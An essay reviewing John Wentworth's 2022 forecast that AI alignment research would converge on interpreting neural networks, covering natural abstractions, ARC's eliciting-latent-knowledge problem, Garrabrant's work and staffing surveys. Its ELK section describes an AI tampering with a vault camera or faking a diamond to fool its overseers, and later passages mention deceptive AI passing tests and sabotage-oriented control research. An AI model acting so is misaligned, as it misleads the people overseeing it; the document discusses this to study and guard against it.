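# John Wentworth's 2022 prediction that alignment research agendas would converge

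## What Wentworth predicted in December 2022

On 1 December 2022 John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, guessed with 40% confidence that over the next one to two years the field would "converge toward primarily working on decoding the internal language of neural nets". He made the forecast in *The Plan − 2022 Update*, a progress report on LessWrong, the web forum where much of the field's informal research appears. He thought such a convergence would give alignment its first real paradigm, a hope he had largely given up by the end of 2024.

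AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people want them to. This is hard partly because nobody writes a modern AI's goals or beliefs into it. A neural network is a very large collection of numbers that a training process adjusts until the network's outputs score well, and training doesn't explain what the numbers stand for. Interpretability research tries to work that out, for example by finding which internal pattern represents a tree and what the network computes with it. Wentworth used "internal language" to mean the form in which a network holds such concepts.

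Wentworth came to alignment from biology and finance. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, he described a puzzle from each field that led him there. Biologists talk about the bacterium E. coli as if it gathers information and acts on goals, but they model it as a plain dynamical system and have no procedure for getting from one description to the other. In finance, well-known theorems suggest that if nobody can extract free money from a system, the system must be maximising some expected utility. Even ideal financial markets don't fit this, because the prices at which they will trade depend on how wealth moved among the traders beforehand. In both cases he wanted to look at a physical system and work out its goals and its model of the world, and the same question applies to neural networks.

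### The plan he was updating

He had set out his programme a year earlier, in *The Plan* (2021). The first step was to clear up basic confusions about agency, or what it means for a system to have goals and a world-model. The second was "ambitious value learning", building an AI that correctly learns human values and optimises for them. He gave the plan better than even odds of working before everyone was killed by artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with at least human ability across the board. His median for the arrival of AGI was 10 to 15 years, which he described as a gut estimate.

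Those odds depended heavily on Wentworth's guess that, within about five years, alignment would move from a preparadigmatic state, where researchers do not know which questions to ask or which tools to use, to a paradigmatic one with a general roadmap and toolset. The terms come from Thomas Kuhn's work on scientific revolutions. In *How can one rationally have very high or very low probabilities*, shminux (2023) also took it as generally accepted in alignment circles that the field was still pre-paradigmatic. Five years from December 2021 is December 2026. Wentworth expected at the very least to have a workable paradigm himself but was less sure that anyone else would "jump on board", which matters for scoring his prediction.

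He thought one reasonably likely route to a paradigm was through abstraction, the way minds summarise a complicated world in a manageable number of concepts. He wanted a kind of thermometer for it, a procedure that extracts the concepts from a trained network or a simulated environment, so that researchers could measure whether a model has the concept of a tree. He hoped to have efficient algorithms ready to demonstrate in the first half of 2022.

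The 2022 Update reported that this mostly did not happen. Wentworth and Jeffery Andrade tried to calculate abstractions in the Game of Life, a simple grid simulation, and basically failed. A more local version of the calculation worked quite well on an image-generating network. Theory had progressed faster than he expected and practice somewhat slower, which he said was a possible sign that the theory was losing touch with reality. Even so, he was slightly more optimistic than the year before. He had privately estimated that the whole plan would take eight years, about three for the core theory and five for getting it to work on real systems, and he judged that progress was on schedule. He wrote that probably the most important change in his view that year came from watching other researchers.

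### The four claims

What he said about the field separates into four claims, and they do not all have the same standing.

- **A.** By early 2022 three theorists had come to work on roughly the same problem: Wentworth, Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Wentworth called the problem abstraction or ontology identification, the latter meaning the search for whatever in an AI's internal model corresponds to the things humans have concepts for.
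- **B.** Interpretability researchers were quickly approaching that problem from the empirical side, but had not fully arrived.
- **C.** Within one to two years the field would work primarily on decoding the internal language of neural networks. This is the claim with the 40% on it.
- **D.** A paradigm would follow, with interpretability as its experimental side and a theory of what to translate network internals into. Researchers would propose more ways of aligning an AI by reading and writing its internal language, rely less on elaborate training schemes, and argue more about which alignment targets a network can naturally express.

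The gap in claim B was about what an interpretation should look like. A researcher might find a component of a network that responds to trees and label it "trees". Wentworth considered this close to useless if the label was only English words with no mathematical structure behind them. He wanted interpretability to map structures in the network to structures in the world, and he thought many researchers had not yet realized that their job included working out which structures the world contains.

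Wentworth gave claim C a number and a deadline but no test, since he did not say whose work counts as the field's or how large a share counts as "primarily". The deadline is also earlier than the one in the original plan. If nothing had converged by December 2024, claim C would have failed with two years left in the plan's five-year window.

For claim D, Wentworth gave an example of his own from August 2022. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) opens by complaining about researchers who describe an overcomplicated training scheme and then add that it would work much better with great interpretability tools. Wentworth argued that tools that good would make the scheme unnecessary. Engineers could find the AI's internal concept for whatever it ought to aim at, find the part of the AI that searches for plans, and rewire the search to aim at the concept. He called this retargeting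 the search. Because the engineers would set the goal directly, it would eliminate the inner alignment problem, in which a network picks up a goal other than the one its designers were training for. Choosing the right goal would remain as hard as before, and he did not think the method was robust enough to try on a superintelligence.

The proposal assumes that the AI has a suitable concept, and that it contains a general search process that someone can point at a new goal. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, doubted the second assumption in the comments. He argued that a network with the computing power for 10^15 operations cannot compare 10^100 plans. It might compare ten, or a million, but then most of the intelligence lies in whatever produced those candidates, which retargeting would not change. Wentworth answered that general methods for producing good candidates exist.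 In a maze, for example, ignoring the walls gives straight-line distance as a rough guide, which works for any start and finish. Another commenter brought up the chess program Stockfish, whose speed depends on shortcuts that only help with winning. Its endgame tables would be useless if its goal were to maximise its number of pawns. Shah came to accept that a trained system could have the architecture Wentworth described, but still expected real ones to be more tuned to the domains they were trained on. They disagreed about how future networks will work inside, and neither could point to an existing network as evidence. *Review of AI Alignment Progress* (2023), written by an outside reader, found "a little hope" in the idea but remained somewhat pessimistic.

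The last part of claim D reflects a change of mind. Wentworth had mostly ignored corrigibility, an AI's willingness to accept correction, because he doubted it was a coherent concept. He concluded from a conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI that value learning also requires solving the mathematical difficulties of corrigibility, so he went back to MIRI's old results against corrigibility, which he now found weak. In old writing on the subject, he also found Yudkowsky's argument that corrigibility may have a simple core, the same for aliens building an AI as for humans. After this he thought corrigibility might be a real concept, but he wasn't convinced. He now thought researchers should find out empirically which candidate targets (human values, corrigibility, doing what the user means, imitating humans) an AI's own concepts express naturally, and choose one on that basis.

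### Researchers converging and minds converging

Wentworth's prediction is easily confused with his better-known claim about convergence, the natural abstraction hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, many kinds of mind, human and artificial, will come to use roughly the same concepts because of how the physical world is structured. On AXRP he gave the example of a water bottle. It contains an astronomical number of particles, but six numbers are enough to describe its position and orientation, and anything interacting with it from a distance can ignore nearly all the rest. LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction* (2022) makes the general point that the information that matters far away from a system is much lower-dimensional than the system itself.

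His favourite evidence was how children learn words. By his count, there are 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort one-megabyte images into apples and everything else, so a learner working by elimination would need about 2^1,000,000 examples, while babies need one or two. Babies must therefore already have some sense of what kinds of things should have a word, and natural abstractions would explain where that sense comes from. The argument shows that human learners start with strong biases, but it doesn't show that neural networks share them. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, also distinguish the hypothesis from the particular mathematics Wentworth built for it, which he and David Lorell later reworked as natural latents.

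Claims A to D are about what researchers work on, so they could all come true even if the hypothesis is false. The whole field might study how networks form concepts and discover that networks form alien ones. Networks and people might also share most of their concepts while the field works on something else. The hypothesis is relevant to the claims because it would make decoding a network's concepts useful. If those concepts resemble ours, people can recognise them and aim an AI at them.

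One commenter on the Update worried that even this might not be enough, because safety could depend on borderline cases, such as whether a palm counts as a tree, where two minds with nearly the same concept can still disagree. Wentworth replied that a concept is a summary of a cluster of things, not a sharp boundary around it. The commenter was not satisfied, since an AI has to act on one side of the boundary or the other, and the exchange did not resolve that point.

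### Why he expected the field to converge

The forecast rests on an argument about how to plan when nobody understands the problem. *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets* (2022), which Wentworth posted six weeks before the Update, considers someone in 1940 who wants to build a solid-state amplifier. Any particular plan will probably fail for reasons nobody can foresee, so it makes sense to work on obstacles that block many plans at once, such as the lack of quick prototyping or of ways to see the electric fields inside a material. Wentworth called such an obstacle a robust bottleneck and thought abstraction was one for alignment. Saying that a network contains no hidden agent requires a principled way to mark off part of a system. Specifying human values requires referring to trees and people, since nobody cares about individual quantum fluctuations. Translating a network's concepts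 into ours also depends on abstraction. Wentworth's daily research stayed the same when he changed his mind about corrigibility, as one would hope when working on a robust bottleneck.

Filan objected on AXRP that although "agent" may be an abstraction, people should not need a philosophy of language to understand agents. Wentworth granted that this was possible, since physicists had worked out force and mass without a general theory of concepts, and researchers might do the same for agency. But he noted that nobody seemed to be making quick progress that way, and said that his own work on abstraction was already helping him understand agency. If he was wrong about that, abstraction would be one research topic among several, and other researchers would have little reason to converge on it.

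Wentworth next argues that when people arrive at one problem from different directions, a paradigm is forming. The Update calls this a "standard hallmark" of a proto-paradigm but cites no historical cases. This also falls short of a paradigm as Wentworth defined one, since three people who share a question do not yet share a roadmap or tools.

If Wentworth and Garrabrant arrived at the same problem independently, that is stronger evidence that it is everyone's bottleneck than if they persuaded each other to work on it. On AXRP, Wentworth spoke of "convergent evolution" from extremely different directions, but in the same interview he said that he had read Yudkowsky's essays in college, followed MIRI's work for years and attended its summer programme in 2019. Garrabrant worked at MIRI. The two men debated the original plan at length in the comments under it, and Wentworth mentioned under the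 Update that they had talked about abstraction in person from time to time. Asked what infrastructure helped him most, Wentworth named LessWrong, its sister site the Alignment Forum and shared offices in Berkeley.

Wentworth replied that plenty of others, some of them on MIRI's staff, had followed its work about as closely without coming round to similar views, so exposure alone does not produce agreement. But he picked out the three after they had agreed, and he did not say how many people knew the same ideas and reached different views. A better test would be whether people outside this circle run into the same obstacle. Wentworth thought that complex systems theorists did to some extent, and that neuroscience could lead to similar intuitions. But when Filan asked whom to follow in biology or economics, the two fields that had led Wentworth to the problem, he could not name anyone who was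 clearly asking the analogous questions. Claim A may well be accurate and still be weak evidence of a bottleneck.

In October 2022 Wentworth cited the convergence of Christiano and Garrabrant as evidence that the bottleneck was robust, and in December he said that researchers were converging because the bottleneck was robust. It's fine to infer a cause from its effect, but the convergence still counts as only one observation.

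Wentworth relied on feedback to get from claim B to claim C. Interpretability researchers can check an idea against a real network, so he expected them to absorb his framing fairly quickly, with some argument along the way. When a commenter asked whether existing methods would be enough, he said that the field would need qualitatively different ones, and that it came up with those pretty regularly. This is hard to reconcile with *The Plan*, where he had warned that iteration only helps people who can recognise progress, and that no amount of improving a glider's range will get it to the moon. He did allow there that failed engineering can drive science, as failed amplifiers did for semiconductors. Still, his premise about feedback looks like the shakiest of his premises, because an experiment can show that a component responds to trees without showing that "trees" is the wrong sort of description.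 Researchers content with English labels could therefore keep succeeding by their own standard.

### A forecast meant to help itself along

Wentworth was also trying to bring about what he predicted. When Filan asked in May 2022 why he expected the field to get its act together within five to ten years, he first said that he was trying to make it happen. Under the Update, a reader asked about his strategy for getting an aligned AI built. He answered that large organisations mostly drift with the prevailing ideas, so if the field settled on decoding networks and expressing its goals in their language, there was a strong chance that the major AI companies would follow. He listed ways he could influence that drift, including "creating public knowledge of various useful lines of alignment research converging" and training people, which had taken up a good part of his year.

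Announcing that researchers are converging is a way to create that knowledge, so the Update was partly an attempt to bring about what it forecast. The LessWrong moderator who selected the post for wider attention had assumed that alignment would never become paradigmatic, but after reading it found the convergence "true and hopeful", while noting that they were not an alignment researcher. If working researchers reacted the same way and changed what they worked on, claim C would be more likely to come true, but its coming true would be weaker evidence that separate lines of research lead to abstraction on their own.

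## Were Christiano, Garrabrant and Wentworth working on the same problem?

By early 2022 Christiano and Wentworth were asking the same question, and written evidence supports this independently of Wentworth's own account. There is much less evidence that Garrabrant was asking it too. All three cared about how one model of the world relates to another, but they wanted different things from a solution, and their research later diverged.

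### Christiano: getting an AI to report what it knows

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrated the problem with the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The vault has a camera and many devices that its owners do not know how to operate in the right combinations. The AI relies on a predictor, which takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor must somehow represent the tampering to predict the footage accurately, but people who see only the footage will not find out. Christiano's group, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), used the name "eliciting latent knowledge", or ELK, for the task of getting such information out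 of an AI.

An obvious first attempt is to add a reporter, a part of the network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People would train it on easy cases where they know the answer, and hope that it also answers correctly in hard ones. Two different kinds of reporter would pass this training. A direct translator converts the predictor's internal state into human terms, while a human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the footage. In the easy cases people believe the truth, so both reporters give the same answers. If the people labelling the data make a mistake, the simulator scores better because it reproduces the mistake. Once the AI can fool people, the two reporters can give different answers. With a perfect fake on the pedestal, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator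 answers that it is there.

Christiano and colleagues looked for a training method that would reliably produce the translator, and tried to find a case where each candidate would fail. One idea was to penalise complicated reporters, since the simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning. But the translator gets more complicated as the predictor grows and the simulator doesn't, so with a large enough predictor the penalty favours the simulator. Another idea was to penalise reporters that use the predictor's calculation of the final footage, which the simulator needs and the translator doesn't. This fails if a thief first rigs the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can notice. The predictor's earlier calculations then already show that people will believe the diamond is safe, so a reporter can give that answer without using the footage.

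The Alignment Research Center later ran a prize for new proposals. One idea in its *ELK prize results* was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, because the simulator answers yes whether the diamond is real or fake. A bad reporter can get around this by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the footage.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) rejected a method if it found a single plausible counterexample, because it wanted one that would work however training had shaped the AI. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that such a method is possible, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. A later reviewer of the announcement post, *ARC's first technical report*, believed the problem was still open.

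### Wentworth: variables that different observers would share

Wentworth wanted a mathematical description of the concepts that a translation has to preserve. His definition changed several times. He and David Lorell worked on the current one, the natural latent, mainly in 2023 and 2024, so it is later than claim A, but it continues the same research. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different internal variables. A variable Λ in Alice's model is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

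- Given Λ, the two parts are independent: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ). Someone who knows Λ learns nothing more about one part by looking at the other.
- Either part alone is enough to work out Λ, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium nearly meets both conditions. Any reasonably large chunk of the gas gives the same reading, and an observer who knows the temperature learns nothing more about one chunk from the detailed motion in a distant one.

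According to the main theorem, Alice can be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever variable he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent. The proof assumes that Bob's variable also makes the two parts independent, so it must contain any information that they share. That includes Alice's variable, since either part reveals it. For the converse, Bob can use either X₁ or X₂ as his variable, because each trivially makes the parts independent. For Alice's variable to be a function of Bob's in both cases, each part must reveal it on its own, which is the second condition.

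Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and two observers each watch a different batch of 500 flips. Given the bias, the batches are independent, so the first condition holds exactly. The share of heads in a batch has a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or about 0.022, so about two times in three an observer will estimate the bias at between 58% and 62%. The observers get nearly the same number without seeing each other's flips. Wentworth and Lorell likewise split 1,000 rolls of a die into two batches, because their error bounds get worse with more parts.

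In nearly every interesting case the conditions hold only approximately. The paper measures the shortfall in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. If Bob's variable misses full independence by at most ε₁ bits, and each part leaves at most ε₂ bits of uncertainty about Alice's variable, then Bob's variable determines Alice's to within ε₁ + 2ε₂ bits. In the paper's worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first result, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair, so the bias determines that result to within about 0.12 bits.

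Carol's result is not a natural latent. Knowing that heads won leaves open whether the bias is 60% or 90%, so the first batch would still help to predict the second. The batches are independent given the exact bias, but no finite batch determines all its decimal places. Rounding the bias makes it easier to recover from a batch, but coarser rounding leaves the batches less independent.

### Garrabrant: coarse and fine descriptions of one world

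Scott Garrabrant's published work is further from both. His 2020 Cartesian frames describe an agent as a table. Each row is something the agent could do, each column is a way the rest of the world could be, and each cell holds the world that results. The same possible worlds allow many such tables, so nobody has to decide in advance where the agent ends and its environment begins. Describing the worlds in less detail produces a coarser table.

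Garrabrant's finite factored sets, from 2021, are closer to abstraction. Judea Pearl's standard approach to causality starts with a list of variables and draws arrows between them. Garrabrant starts with a finite set of possible worlds and looks for ways to split it into independent factors, much as the numbers from 0 to 3 split into two binary digits. Every question about the world then has a history, which is the smallest set of factors that determines its answer. One question comes before another if its history is part of the other's.

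Suppose a bit X is independent of whether it matches a second bit Y, but Y is not independent of whether they match. The natural factors are then X and whether the bits match. Y depends on both factors, so X comes before Y. A diagram with only X and Y could not give that order, because it has no variable for whether they match. Choosing good variables is a large part of abstraction, so Garrabrant's work bears on Wentworth's problem. But it concerns one set of possible worlds, with no second mind whose concepts need translating.

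A commenter on the Update couldn't tell which of Garrabrant's work Wentworth meant, and said the titles of Garrabrant's recent posts did not seem relevant. In November 2022 Garrabrant had begun a series on "geometric rationality", which deals with betting and bargaining. Wentworth replied that he did not think Garrabrant had published much on the topic yet, and that the two of them had not caught up for a while. His claim about Garrabrant therefore rested largely on their private conversations, which readers could not check.

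### How much the three had in common

The evidence is better for Christiano. Wentworth had earlier written about a "pointers problem", the question of what in the world, or in another model, corresponds to the variables in an agent's own model. In December 2021, a year before Wentworth made claim A, Christiano and colleagues judged this problem "essentially equivalent" to ontology identification.

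They also credited researchers at MIRI with taking an interest in ontology identification long before ARC did, so the field already knew about the problem. But Christiano reached it by his own route. He had been looking for a way to learn what a dangerous goal-seeking AI knows without training the AI itself, and realised that people might be unable to use that knowledge once they had it. This makes the agreement more informative than if he had taken the problem over from MIRI. However, ARC used "ontology identification" for the special case of ELK in which the predictor is a tidy probabilistic model, and could not say whether that case made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty. That is weak support for Wentworth's view that he had found a robust bottleneck.

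Another commenter on the Update thought that the two approaches shared the core idea of mismatched ontologies but were otherwise quite different, since Wentworth prioritized mathematical definitions and ARC worked heuristically. The commenter asked whether the mathematics was necessary. ARC acknowledged that it had no formal definition of knowledge, but thought it didn't need one yet because every method so far had failed in cases where the AI clearly had the information.

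I think the bigger difference lies in what each side took for granted.

Wentworth's theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but Wentworth and Lorell leave the agents to work out which words refer to which variables. ARC more or less assumed that one exists and asked how to train a network to translate rather than imitate a person. The theorem also requires both agents to make the same predictions about the parts of the world in question, whereas the AI in the vault is dangerous because it can predict things that people can't.

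ARC worried most about AIs whose internals are so messy that people would recognise no concepts in them. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, such AIs should be rare. Wentworth was betting that ARC's worst case would seldom come up, while ARC wanted a method that would still work if it did. Wentworth could therefore have succeeded completely without solving ARC's problem. Claim A holds for the question he and Christiano were asking, but that is little reason to expect them to end up with the same tools.

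### The 2023 critique

In March 2023 Chan, Lang and Jenner published a long review of Wentworth's theory, in which they doubted his statement that its core was "80% nailed down". One of their objections concerns the main difference between his work and ARC's. Wentworth's theorems cover how much information one variable carries about another, but not how hard that information is to extract. Cryptographers use functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, even when the output carries all the information in the input. Two minds could likewise hold the same information in forms that neither can translate. Wentworth agreed completely, and said he had mainly been working on this problem for the previous month.

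Wentworth disputed a second objection, that the results depend on how one divides up the world. The critics imagined two particles that are always on the same side of zero. Their positions share information, but the shared information disappears if one describes the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. He replied that the local structure of the universe gives a strongly preferred way to divide it up. The critics were not persuaded, since physicists find the centre of mass a reasonable description.

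They also pointed out that the theorems dealt with infinite limits, while useful concepts apply at limited distances, as the speed of a spinning gear matters only to someone nearby. Wentworth accepted this too, and later said that the finite case had proved harder than he expected. In the Update, he had announced a satisfying proof about the mathematical form that natural abstractions take. The review reported that he now told the critics the proof was wrong and the statement itself had an 80% chance of being false. At least one of the results behind the Update's report of fast theoretical progress had therefore failed within four months.

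The 2025 paper answers the objection about infinite limits with theorems that cover finite systems and include error bounds. It deals with the second objection by assuming that Alice and Bob already agree on how to split the world into X₁ and X₂. The problem of extracting the information remains. At the end of 2025 Wentworth and Lorell acknowledged that their theory explained much less about how minds represent information than about which information they need. By then they had mostly turned from natural latents to looking for the next piece of the theory.

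### Where ARC and Garrabrant went next

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now focuses instead on estimating, from a network's weights, how often the network will behave catastrophically. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by one of its researchers, describes a plan to train the network until this estimate is acceptably low. Testing the network on sample inputs is not enough, because a deceptive AI could behave well on every input that anyone tries. ARC therefore wants estimates that never assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. It already has an algorithm that estimates the average output of one simple type of network in this way. Averaged over possible settings of the weights, the algorithm is more efficient than sampling.

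Such an estimate doesn't require anyone to match the network's concepts with human ones. That matching becomes necessary when someone has to specify which outcomes are good. The researcher considers this specification the most neglected part of the agenda. One difficulty is distinguishing an AI that makes the world good from one that makes its user think the world is good, which is very close to distinguishing the direct translator from the human simulator. ARC also hopes to detect when an output looks good for the wrong reasons, but that work is mostly on hold, and the researcher could not explain how the detection would work.

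The worry that information may be present but unreadable also applies to trained networks. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights could be this unreadable, then in the worst case studying the finished network would not reveal how it works. ARC's answer is to watch structure form during training, while Wentworth and Lorell still hope to find natural abstractions by looking inside trained networks.

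Garrabrant published on abstraction again in December 2024, when he and several co-authors, including Leon Lang from the 2023 critique, extended finite factored sets into factored space models. Causal diagrams work poorly when some variables are exact functions of others, as an object's position in a picture is a function of the pixels. Factored space models can represent the pixels and the object together. This work is much closer to the interest Wentworth attributed to Garrabrant than anything Garrabrant had published by 2022, but it is still a theory of causal structure and does not address how to translate between two minds.

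## Did interpretability and the rest of the field converge?

By December 2024, alignment researchers had not converged on decoding the internal language of neural networks. Interpretability grew quickly, but far more people worked on training models to give better outputs. Most interpretability researchers also did not take up Wentworth's question of what structures the world contains for a network to represent.

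### Counting the field

The one to two years Wentworth gave for his prediction ended in December 2024. His word "primarily" most naturally means that more than half of the field's staff, papers, funding or separate agendas would be devoted to decoding neural networks. On a weaker reading, decoding only had to become the largest single line of work.

Three yearly surveys allow a rough check. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* covers 2023. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, by technicalities, Stag and colleagues, came out on 29 December 2024, four weeks after the prediction's deadline. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* covers the year to November 2025. The reviewers used public information and, in the later surveys, spent only an hour or two on each entry, so their staff figures are informed guesses.

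| Estimated full-time staff | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training models on their outputs | about 1,000 | 1,000+ | over 500 |
| Interpretability (main entry) | about 80 | 100+ | 100–200 |
| Sparse autoencoders, an interpretability method | no separate figure | 10–50 | 50–100 |
| Evaluations of what models can and will do | about 63 | 100+ | split into 12 agendas |
| Control | about 10 | 9 | 5–50 |

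The first row covers methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Control means getting useful work out of an AI safely even if it is trying to sabotage its users.

The main interpretability entry for 2024 leaves out some smaller groups. Adding up the top of every range in that part of the survey, and counting "100+" as 100, gives about 290 people, with a lot of double counting. That is still less than a third of the number of people training models on their outputs.

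Wentworth could fairly object that much of this training is ordinary product work, and the 2024 reviewers called it a "non-agenda". Without it, the main interpretability entry is level with evaluations, at 100+ each, so decoding was at best tied for the largest line of work. The reviewers also saw the field moving in other directions. In 2023 they thought the big companies were betting everything on scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people supervise stronger AI. In 2024 they reported a continuing turn towards control.

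The surveys have no usable funding totals for the biggest lines of work, so they can't be used to answer the question by comparing funding. Interpretability looks strongest when measured by papers, though the counts by category cover only 2025. That year's *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety* lists 202 entries under "White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)", about a quarter of its roughly 800 links, and 183 under "Evals". It lists only 18 under the two main headings for training on outputs, perhaps because the company teams that do most of this work publish little. Interpretability also accounts for 14 of the survey's roughly 70 agendas.

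By late 2025 the staff figures were closer. The 14 interpretability agendas add up to between 384 and 934 people, against "over 500" for training on outputs. But the reviewers had redrawn their categories, and two of the 14 agendas name the same ten researchers. The fall from 1,000+ people training models on their outputs also probably reflects a change in counting, since it is hard to believe that half of them left in a year. Even if interpretability had caught up by then, the deadline for claim C had passed a year earlier.

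### What interpretability researchers thought they were doing

Claim B was that interpretability researchers were approaching Wentworth's problem and would soon see it his way. In *Interpretability Dreams* (May 2023), Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, set out a quite different way of working. He wanted to study small pieces of a network "without an a priori theory", because researchers who look for something in a network often find it whether or not it is there. For instance, an image network has detectors for snouts, fur and eyes just before the layer where it detects dog heads. If a researcher trains a probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal state, to find dogs in that earlier layer, the probe will work even though the network has not yet put the parts together.

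Wentworth wanted to work out mathematically which structures the world contains and then find them in networks. Olah's warning applies to that approach too, since a theorist could mistake a correlated pattern for the predicted structure.

They did share an interest in whether different networks learn the same features, which Olah called universality. If they do, researchers could build something like a periodic table of visual features, and if not, it makes more sense to concentrate on the few models that matter most to society. The question is close to the natural abstraction hypothesis, but Olah expected to answer it by cataloguing networks and did not think interpretability depended on the answer. He still considered interpretability pre-paradigmatic, and thought researchers would learn more by following their own tastes than by working backwards from safety goals.

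Olah's immediate obstacle was superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. This makes single neurons hard to interpret. Sparse autoencoders became the main tool for separating the concepts. Researchers record the network's internal activity as a list of numbers, x, and train a second network, the autoencoder, to rebuild x as a weighted sum of directions, x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ. There are usually many more directions than numbers in x, but only a few of the weights a may be non-zero at once. In the basic version, training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus λ(|a₁| + … + |aₙ|), where a larger λ means fewer active directions and a less accurate reconstruction. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate each direction and give it a label, such as "legal language".

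The method does assume that any one situation in the world involves only a few of the many things a network represents. At the end of 2024 Wentworth agreed that this pattern is common, but he thought many other patterns probably matter too. A label such as "legal language" also has no mathematical structure behind it, a fault he complained of in 2022.

Other researchers soon found more problems with sparse autoencoders. Arb Research lists two such papers, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose, and *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, which refers to language networks that have not been trained. If two runs on the same data learn different features, neither has found the network's single true set of features. And if the method gives readable features even for an untrained network, readability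 is poor evidence that a feature is something the network learned. Both results weaken the hope of reading natural abstractions directly from a sparse autoencoder. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results on practical tasks and gave the method lower priority. Even so, it had 44 papers in 2025, the most of any interpretability agenda.

Some researchers responded by changing their aims. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) describes work that applies lightweight tools such as probes to concrete safety problems instead of trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It estimates that 30 to 60 people work on this approach, whose leading statement came from Neel Nanda and colleagues at DeepMind. A probe that flags deception only has to separate deceptive cases from honest ones, so researchers don't need a theory of what deception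 is or of which features of the world the network uses to represent it.

Wentworth had expected feedback from experiments to lead interpretability researchers to adopt his framing. At DeepMind, it instead led researchers to favor tools that work on a given task, whether or not anyone knows what structure in the world those tools detect.

A few groups did start from the environment. Simplex, which had between one and ten people in 2024, asks what structures a system must track to predict the future, then looks for them in networks. Its researchers reported that transformers represent "belief states", roughly what an ideal predictor would believe about the hidden state of whatever produces the data. This is very close to what Wentworth had in mind. The 2023 and 2024 reviewers also put ontology identification first among the ways interpretability might help alignment. In 2025 Arb Research classified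 it under theory, where the natural abstractions agenda had at most ten people.

The theorists may have converged more than the experimenters. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, wrote in *Research Reflections* that over a decade in AI safety he had mostly watched research partnerships drift apart. He thought this happened because researchers in a pre-paradigmatic field have to judge progress by their own taste, which eventually diverges. But in spring 2025, his conversations with Garrabrant and others began to feel like work on a shared problem. He was especially impressed by Sam Eisenstat's theory of "condensation", which he considered a major mathematical advance in Wentworth's programme, although Eisenstat has philosophical disagreements with Wentworth. Demski was describing only a handful of theorists, and he acknowledged that others might not share his sense of convergence.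 If he is right, much of their convergence came after the period Wentworth's prediction covered.

### Images or text

At the end of 2024 Wentworth argued that most interpretability researchers should study image generators instead of language models, because pixels are closer to the physical world than words, which are already someone's high-level description of it. A pattern linking the words "human" and "dog" inside a language model doesn't show how that pattern relates to actual humans and dogs. To find dogs in an image generator, researchers first have to understand the simpler patterns that make up a dog, and Wentworth wanted to learn about those simpler patterns.

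Interpretability researchers disagreed in the comments. One asked why pairs of words and Monty Python references were any worse to study than edges, curves and dog fur. This researcher expected results to mostly carry over between language and images, because both reflect the structure of the universe. The laws that govern when a network becomes modular, or how it corrects errors in its own activity, should be much the same in both. The commenter thought the field was still working out such laws and was a long way from checking whether an AI would kill anyone.

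Wentworth replied that this was the problem. He said researchers were asking about things inside the network, when the important questions were about the things in the world that the network represents. He thought the focus on language models was largely why it looked so hard to connect the two.

Another commenter called images a mess because a picture is a grid of coloured dots showing a three-dimensional scene from one angle. Text has already been usefully processed, and its words map more naturally to human concepts. Wentworth considered that processing one of the main things interpretability had to explain.

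Some also argued for language models on practical grounds. One commenter had heard that more techniques work on larger and smarter models, though another would have bet weakly that larger models are harder to interpret. Someone else compared the choice to testing climbing equipment, which should be done on big cliffs if people will need to climb big cliffs.

The objection about general laws is a good one for research on how networks learn, but Wentworth was asking what they learn, and the choice of data plainly matters for that. Olah's experience gives Wentworth some support. Most of the large-scale organisation Olah described came from vision models, including families of detectors for the same thing at different angles, sizes or colours. Olah thought superposition made similar organisation hard to find in language models, but expected to find it there eventually. Whoever is right, the exchange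 is direct evidence against claim B, because two years after the forecast, working interpretability researchers had heard Wentworth's framing and did not accept it.

### The consequences he expected

Claim D depended on claim C, but its parts could have come true separately.

The predicted paradigm did not arrive. In 2025 hundreds of people worked on the experimental side, but very few worked on the theory it was meant to join. Anthropic's alignment researchers described mechanistic interpretability as centred on decoding the algorithms inside networks, and added that there was "ample space for other approaches" to understanding how a model thinks.

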